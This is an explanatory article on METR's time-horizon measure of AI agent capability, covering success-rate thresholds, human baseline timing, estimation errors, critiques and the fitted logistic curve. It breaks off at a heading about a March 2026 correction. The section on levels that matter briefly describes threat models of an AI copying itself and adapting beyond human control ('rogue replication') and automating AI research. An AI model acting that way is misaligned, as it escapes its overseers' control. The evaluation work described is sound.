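# Success-Rate Thresholds and Task Length in Judging How Capable AI Is

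## What a time horizon is and why it needs a success rate

A time horizon measures how capable an AI agent is by the length of the tasks it completes at a chosen success rate. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Task length means the time a skilled human needs, regardless of how long the agent takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit research institute, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's graph of rising horizons is now often cited in arguments about how soon AI will replace workers, speed up research or become dangerous.

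### Why a benchmark percentage says little

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the percentage a system gets right. This percentage can rank two systems on the same test, but it is a poor guide to how much better one is than the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to a school exam, where nobody would conclude that a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in maths is 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. A system that scores zero may still have some ability, and one that scores 100% may still have room to improve.

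*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, lists further defects in benchmarks. Many consist of artificial tasks with no economic value. Designers often keep only the questions that the best current models get wrong, which skews any comparison with people. Models also reach top scores on new benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark can measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a paragraph, and the models of a few years later. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, episode *47*, 2026) that people used to handle this by noting that models once did simple problems and now did much harder ones, and then arguing about how far apart the two were. Forecasting is harder still. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict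 a benchmark score for the AIs of 2035, because nobody has yet built a benchmark that would challenge them.

In early 2025 the best models beat experts on most exam-style questions, yet they could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, suggested that agents had most of the knowledge and skill needed for each step but went wrong when stringing many steps together. If so, the length of a task should predict failure better than the amount of knowledge it requires.

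### Length at a chosen success rate

Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra with earlier versions of the idea. Ngo, whose definition METR shared in its announcement thread, proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI) by time limits. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*. This standard is demanding and hard to test, because a tester would have to sample most of the cognitive tasks people do. METR took the more limited approach of measuring how often an agent succeeds on a fixed collection of tasks, its task suite.

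The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed skilled people on most of them and ran each agent on each task about eight times, scoring every run as a success or a failure. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes most of an hour, and speeding up a trading back-test with custom graphics-card code takes a full working day.

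An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. In METR's first results, the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. The longest task an agent can do therefore depends on how often it has to succeed. For those models, it is a few minutes if they must succeed almost every time, and around four hours if one success in ten is enough.

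METR fits a curve to each agent's results to predict how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. For example, an agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. Its 80% time horizon is always shorter. Time horizons at higher success rates, such as 99%, would be useful, but METR's task suite is too small to measure them.

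Hours are easier to grasp than percentages, but like percentages, they don't measure ability in even steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's 50% estimate rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Lewis argues that each added hour can't be an equal gain in capability, because that one step would then outweigh all the AI progress before it.

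### One system, two numbers

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. The first is more than five times the second. GPT-5 should therefore succeed at about five in ten tasks of the longer length and about eight in ten of the shorter. Based on METR's curve, a newspaper could fairly have reported either that AI now does two-hour programming jobs or that it fails at more than one in five half-hour jobs.

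People who follow the field closely drew different conclusions. tdko took GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that included a curve with a four-hour horizon at the end of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the 50% figures and concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The success rate explains only part of the difference, because tdko compared GPT-5 with an aggressive forecast while Greenblatt compared it with past progress. Greenblatt had also thought a jump to eight hours was possible, and it did not happen.

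The two thresholds show a similar pace of progress. GPT-5's horizon was about a quarter longer than the previous best at each threshold. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar match over six years of models, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. The choice of threshold does change the length of the horizon, and sometimes the ranking of models. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 held the record at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 80%, with 20 minutes.

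Neither GPT-5 figure is precise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 4.5 hours for the first and from 8 to 65 minutes for the second. The figures also depend on the task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, and on the larger suite the estimates for the same GPT-5 are 3 hours 34 minutes for the first figure and 32 minutes for the second.

### Common misreadings

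In an essay on the chart, the journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". METR addresses the most common mistakes on the page where it publishes its figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One of the paper's main authors added a longer and blunter list for METR in January 2026.

The January list describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate. It is easily mistaken for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work on software continuously for 30 hours, and METR then measured the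 model's 50% horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. One commenter in tdko's thread held the gap against Anthropic, while admitting that any model will "work" for 30 hours if one slows it down enough. METR's figure does not refute Anthropic's, because Anthropic reported running time and METR measured task length by how long the work takes people.

A two-hour horizon also describes only the tasks in METR's suite, not everything a person can do in two hours. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, written when the best 50% horizons were about an hour, gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores. People took a median of 112 seconds per chore and got about 73% right, while the best AI systems got a little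 over 40%.

Another weak spot, seen more recently, is work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

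Even inside the suite, a 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and the agent's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore helps only if it is one of those with mixed results.

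METR rejects the inference that agents with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's work and so replace a worker, which is the most consequential misreading of time horizons. It has several reasons besides the narrow range of tasks. The people it times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a task that takes them eight hours may take somebody who knows the project much less time. The tasks also come with full instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, whereas Todd argues in *The most important graph in AI* that most valuable work consists of finding out what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and carrying projects over days or weeks.

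Even tasks below the horizon may not be safe to delegate. According to the January list, some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are damaging and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't necessarily double the amount of automation. A better agent may need help half as often but still take up as much of its supervisor's time, because its remaining failures are more complicated.

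### What counts as one task

Under METR's measure, a series of short tasks does not add up to a long one. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, it has done work that would take a person a thousand hours. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could give the problems to a thousand people, or a thousand copies of the agent, and have all the answers within an hour. The same rule applies to searching ten million words for one fact.

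A long task in METR's sense is a single piece of work that nobody can easily split up. The typical case is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers what has already failed can understand. An agent that loses track of the work halfway through may leave behind a system that still does not work, whereas an agent that solves half of a thousand separate problems has produced five hundred correct answers, and other people can take on the rest.

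In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out a problem with this rule to Rein. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how. Far fewer people know how to solve the equation, but a measure based on time treats the two tasks alike. Rein replied that this is deliberate. He said older benchmarks already track how rare an ability is, and models had become "geniuses in some sense" by that measure while still struggling with ordinary errands. METR wanted to separate out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein conceded that this is speculative. Because the measure tries to leave out expertise, a horizon is a poor guide to any danger or benefit that depends mainly on rare knowledge.

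### The levels that matter

These measurements matter because of two kinds of capability. A transformative capability is one sufficient to change the economy or the pace of research on a large scale. METR had change of this size in mind when it projected, in its announcement, that agents might carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade, with "enormous stakes" for good and ill. A catastrophic capability is one sufficient to cause, or substantially help cause, mass harm or the loss of human control. Examples from Kwa and colleagues include an AI that develops chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by itself, and one that copies itself and adapts beyond human control.

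The two overlap, because AI that automates AI research would be transformative almost by definition, and METR also treats it as a route to catastrophe. METR considered both this route and "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. It judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5 in both respects, citing among other evidence a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Such a judgment depends on a view about how long a task an agent must be able to complete, and how often it must succeed, before it is a cause for concern.

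Measuring a time horizon does not settle what success rate, on what length of task, should count as significant, or for whom. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless without the last fraction of a percent of reliability, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* sees the same split within ordinary software work, where an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time is a marvel for a developer who checks the output and keeps the good runs, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. An attacker who can fail many times unnoticed may need only a low success rate.

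## How the length of a task is measured

METR states time horizons in hours of human work, so a horizon can be no more accurate than the hours METR assigns to its tasks. It gets most of these hours by paying skilled people, called baseliners, to do the tasks and timing them. It relies on estimates for the other tasks, including most of the longest ones.

### Timing the baseliners

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues based the first time-horizon estimates on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

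On most tasks, a baseliner works in the same computer environment as the agents and gets the same written instructions. These run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and come with any code, data or documentation the task needs. METR asks baseliners to reach a target score as quickly as they can. It records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating. Getting help from AI tools usually counts as cheating.

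METR pays baseliners for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues admit that, because of these bonuses, a baseliner could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up early and moving on to a more promising task.

The researchers also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see where the time went. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. Much of the measured length of a short task therefore has little to do with how hard the work is.

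### From several attempts to one length

Baseliners made 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute, and 286 succeeded. METR ignores the failures when it calculates how long a task is. To use them, it would have to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time spent, which would take far more attempts than it can afford. Kwa and colleagues also argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise.

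METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 20 minutes, 1 hour and 3 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together:

∛(20 × 60 × 180) = ∛216,000 = 60 minutes

The ordinary average would be 87 minutes, because the slowest person pulls it up. In the geometric mean, someone who takes three times as long as the middle person and someone who takes a third as long cancel out. This suits the data because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average does.

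Ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose a fourth baseliner gives up on the same task but would have finished it after nine hours. Including that time would raise the task's measured length from 1 hour to 1 hour 44 minutes. The distortion is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated the length of the longest tasks and, as a result, the pace of AI progress.

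METR also calculated a 50% time horizon for the baseliners themselves. It was about an hour and a half, although one would expect about eight hours because METR paid for up to eight. METR considers the result artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a fixed success rate such as 50% has no clear link to how reliable people are. It proposes that an agent reaches human level only when it succeeds at least as often as people do at every task length.

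### The three sources of tasks

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the developer picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the answer is credentials.txt. METR wrote these tasks because models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost nothing longer. It timed its own employees on them, using a web app whose clock runs only while the person reads and answers the question. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would make the measured time for a two-second task far too long.

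Most of the suite, 157 tasks, comes from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. METR calls a group of similar tasks a family. In one family, the agent has to construct a crossword, on a 3×3 grid in one version and a 5×5 grid in another. An agent that can do one version can probably do the others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

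The remaining five tasks come from RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended problems in machine learning research. One task is to restore as much as possible of a language model's ability to predict text after somebody has scrambled the part that represents words as numbers. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long because it gave baseliners eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. This length is therefore a time limit, whereas the length of an HCAST task is the time successful people took to finish it. An agent succeeds on a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR let baseliners use AI tools on RE-Bench, so the human scores may be somewhat too high.

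The need to time people also influences which tasks METR includes. A single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them, partly because timing people on such tasks would cost more. The tasks don't involve other people or agents, the environment rarely changes by itself, and efficient use of scarce resources seldom matters. Few tasks take people between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, which makes horizons in that range hard to measure.

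Changing the mix of tasks can change the results substantially. For the January 2026 suite, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised the human times of 26 others. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

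### Where estimates take over

METR has no usable human completion time for some tasks, because nobody attempted them under test conditions or nobody succeeded. A researcher estimates the length of these tasks, sometimes by consulting an expert or looking at how long METR's staff needed to check that the task worked. Kwa and colleagues estimated 21 of their tasks this way, about one in eight. Fithian and Drew Nguyen put the share at 29% in the January 2026 suite.

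Human times are most often estimated, rather than measured, for the longest tasks. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before. METR warns that the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The lengths of the much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update are also estimates, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cost is an obvious obstacle to timing people on such tasks. Three successful attempts at a month-long task would take three months of skilled work, and METR would also have to pay for failed attempts.

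Very long tasks may also not be single pieces of work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that people can divide up a month-long software project but not an hour of debugging, and that many such projects may be only collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the parts. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need.

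### How large the errors are

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) measured how much human times vary by comparing baseliners who had completed the same task. He also checked researchers' estimates against the times of people who later did the tasks. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. For a task with a true length of two hours, a typical baseliner might take between 40 minutes and 6 hours, and a typical estimate might be between 30 minutes and 8 hours.

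Averaging the times of several baseliners gives a better estimate of a task's length. If three baseliners succeed, Barry's figures imply that the geometric mean of their times will be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in four cases out of five. But most of the tasks of eight hours or more have no times from successful baseliners to average.

These errors can bias the horizons rather than cancel out. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks it lists as its longest, since a 5-hour task wrongly estimated at 15 hours ends up near the top of the list. An agent that completes such a task gets credit for more than it has done. To gauge the effect, Barry added further random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizons moved, and extrapolated backwards to lengths with no error. This suggested that the 50% horizons of the best models of early 2026 were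 about 30% too high, but he could not rule out anything from no correction to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizons were perhaps 20% too low, because they are more sensitive to long tasks that METR has wrongly labelled as short. In a simpler test, he treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widens the confidence intervals by 14%. The horizons change much more if METR's baseliners are assumed to be consistently faster or slower than the people one has in mind. If that difference is as large as the typical difference between baseliners, every horizon rises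 or falls by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. They point out that even if all their task lengths were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that do days or weeks of software work within a decade.

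This defence fails if the error is larger for some task lengths than for others. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. It includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The estimates were too low compared with the times of METR's contractors, mainly for the easiest repairs. This made the weaker models look worse than they were, so progress looked faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

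### Newcomers and people who know the project

Unlike METR's baseliners, an employee doing similar work already knows the code, remembers earlier bugs and can tell whether the company would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge "context".

To see how much familiarity with a project matters, METR gave five real issues from one of its own software projects to both the project's maintainers and outside baseliners. In one, a program crashed because it could not find a file for a plot. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a baseliner in 81, and both fixes were usable as they were. Another issue required a change to a statistical procedure, which took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's version still needed corrections. Overall, the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

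At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The gap may well be smaller for METR's benchmark tasks, because they are self-contained and inside knowledge helps less. METR still says that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need.

Kwa and colleagues also gave the issues to three AI models, GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents did about as well as expected from the baseliners' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Five issues are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense because an agent starting on an unfamiliar project is much like a newcomer. To an employer, the same agent can therefore look impressive compared with a freelancer but slow to become useful compared with the person who already does the job.

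### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

A task's length is useful for measuring AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This was clearly true across METR's original suite, where the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and a relationship that is strong over such a wide range can be nearly absent within parts of it.

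Nguyen and Fithian looked for such stretches. They used a method from educational testing, which estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from who answered what correctly. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In their main model, the odds of success depend on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − βθ

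Here *p* is the chance of success, α the system's ability, θ the task's difficulty and β a constant shared by all systems. METR's method in effect assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian required only that difficulty never falls as human time rises, and estimated the rest of the curve from the data. They also accounted for the tendency of tasks in the same family to be similarly hard.

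The curve stayed close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was flat. The time baseliners spend on instructions may partly explain the flat stretch, since two ten-minute tasks can involve very different amounts of actual work. Nguyen and Fithian's model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did.

The correction matters most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which date from the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new estimate falls outside METR's 95% confidence interval, while for the strongest systems the methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks longer than those in the suite. If the curve flattens again, for example between a week and a month, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability.

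They also plotted the ability scores without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons for the leading models. METR's chart therefore seems to reflect the models' ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful.

Outside software, the link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is can be weak. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR compared different kinds of work in July 2025 and found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. They questioned whether a time horizon was a sound measure for such tasks. The correlation may be low because people spend most of their time watching, and a long video can come with an easy question. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time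 predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay sceptical of METR's extrapolations, raises a more basic doubt about whether length measures the ability to get things done. If it did, it should help explain differences between people, but it is hard to see how Isaac Newton or James Watt achieved what they did by having a longer time horizon than their contemporaries. METR can reply, as Rein did about expertise, that the measure leaves out such differences on purpose, but then a long horizon would not by itself mean the ability to make major discoveries.

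### Disputes over the human data

Critics of METR's data have focused on the small number of long tasks and on who did the timing. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so an AI company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

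Barry's analysis shows that a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon by hours. When he left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed one of these tasks every time and succeeded on the other three a quarter to half of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of the four and 86% of the time on the last. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem.

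METR's main response has been to add tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated 50% horizon on the original suite and 2.3 times on the January 2026 suite. But most of the added long tasks have no measured human time, and the confidence intervals don't allow for errors in task lengths.

The choice of baseliners is harder to check. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. METR's pay scheme would encourage this, because it rewards people for leaving tasks they are unlikely to finish. Hard tasks would then look too short compared with easy ones, recent models would look weaker than they are, and real progress would be faster than METR reports. An uneven error like this could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for it.

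A reply to shash42's post concedes that METR's current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but defends the trend by pointing to six years of earlier models and similar trends on other benchmarks. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), does not accept the other benchmarks as independent support. In a comment on Transformer, he objects that many of their task lengths are annotators' guesses, that their tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that AI companies train heavily for all of the benchmarks. If he is right, the benchmarks could all be wrong in the same direction.

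His objection about guesswork applies much less to the shorter tasks in METR's suite. About four in five of the January 2026 tasks under eight hours have measured human times, compared with about one in six of the longer ones. The evidence that horizons grew from seconds to a few hours therefore comes mostly from people METR timed, but evidence for growth beyond a working day relies mostly on estimates.

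## How test results become 50 and 80 percent horizons

METR takes an agent's 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve. Even the 228-task suite has few tasks at any given length, so the horizons depend partly on the curve shape METR assumes.

### The curve and the formula

METR assumes a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use when an outcome is either a success or a failure. Barry of METR sets out the model in his note on modelling assumptions. It works with the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

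ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length, *h* the agent's 50% horizon and β the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and the success rate is 50%. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For 99%, the bracket is 1/99.

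Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, where β is the slope. A slope of 1 halves the odds with each doubling, while a slope of 0.6 reduces them by about a third.

The formula works only if the slope is in the right units. Barry's version uses natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's model with base-2 logarithms, so their slope is the change in log-odds per doubling of task length, which is 0.69 times as large as Barry's. A slope of 0.6 in Barry's units is 0.42 in theirs. Putting 0.42 into the formula above by mistake would turn an 80% horizon of 71 minutes into one of about 26.

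For each agent, METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. The calculation does not use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth on METR's chart is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

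To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. It draws task families first, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Redrawing only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because an agent's attempts at the same task tend to turn out the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

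### Two agents with the same 50% horizon

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other a slope of 1.

| Success rate | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The two agents have the same 50% horizon, but someone who needs an 80% success rate could give the second agent tasks two and a half times as long. Reporting only the 50% horizon would hide this difference. The first agent is more likely to succeed only on tasks longer than 12 hours. On a 24-hour task, it has a 40% chance of success, compared with 33% for the second agent.

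The first agent closely resembles Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's corrected horizons for that model are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a roughly tenfold difference that implies a slope of 0.6. The 99% horizon of 20 seconds comes only from the formula, and METR has never claimed to have measured it.

### Why METR reports 50% and 80% but not 99%

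The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate because it is one of the two numbers METR fits directly. Horizons at other success rates also depend on the slope, so an error in the slope affects them. In the example above, misjudging the slope as 1 instead of 0.6 would raise the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to 3 hours without changing the 50% horizon.

The curve is also steepest at 50%, so a small error in the success rate changes the horizon least there. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted success rate drops from 50% to 49% when tasks get 7% longer. A drop from 80% to 79% takes an 11% increase in length, and a drop from 99% to 98% takes tasks more than three times as long. Mistaking a 98% success rate for 99% would therefore overstate the 99% horizon by a factor of more than three.

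METR originally calculated the 80% horizon mainly to check whether the growth trend depended on the choice of 50%. It did not, since the doubling times were nearly equal, at 207 and 204 days. Readers can also use the two horizons to work out the slope, which is ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. For example, GPT-5's first published horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes give a slope of about 0.8.

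But METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon, rather than measuring dependability separately. It fits that curve to all the results instead of looking for the tasks on which an agent succeeds four times in five. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the high and low success rates independently. If an agent improves only at very long tasks, its curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has not become worse at anything. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January 2026 list of limitations, calls the 20% and 80% horizons "kind of fake" for this reason. The 20% horizon also often exceeds the longest task in the suite. For the first agent in the example, it would be 121 hours, four times the length of that task.

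METR gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices in the analysis. Since the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

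Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR's entire suite has 228 tasks, with lengths from one second to 30 hours. A standard calculation gives the same number as Kwa's estimate. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so roughly 300 straight successes are needed to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. The tasks must also be diverse, or the test may miss the kind of problem that would make the agent fail in real use.

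Task quality is as much of an obstacle to measuring a 99% horizon as the number of tasks. Kwa says the measurement requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% of tasks at every length were impossible because of faults in the test, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero. The same faults would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

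### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it predicts only about one failure in 700 one-minute tasks. Real agents fail easy tasks more often than that, perhaps because they misread an instruction or submit an answer in the wrong format.

These failures affect the curve a lot because METR's fitting method heavily penalises a curve that gives a near-zero probability to something that happened. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks is about 1.9%, nearly 14 times as high as with a slope of 1, so a few failures on such tasks are enough to make the fitted slope shallower. Barry's example is an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%.

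A shallower slope lowers the 80% horizon and, for strong agents, raises the 50% horizon. To measure this, Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered agent is at least as good as the real one at every task, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The real agent's 50% horizon is therefore 12 hours partly because it makes mistakes on short tasks.

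Only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon in this test. Barry attributes this to the model being closest to the upper end of the suite, where few longer tasks constrain the curve. For weaker agents, METR has plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point, so failures on very short tasks can't move that point far.

### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

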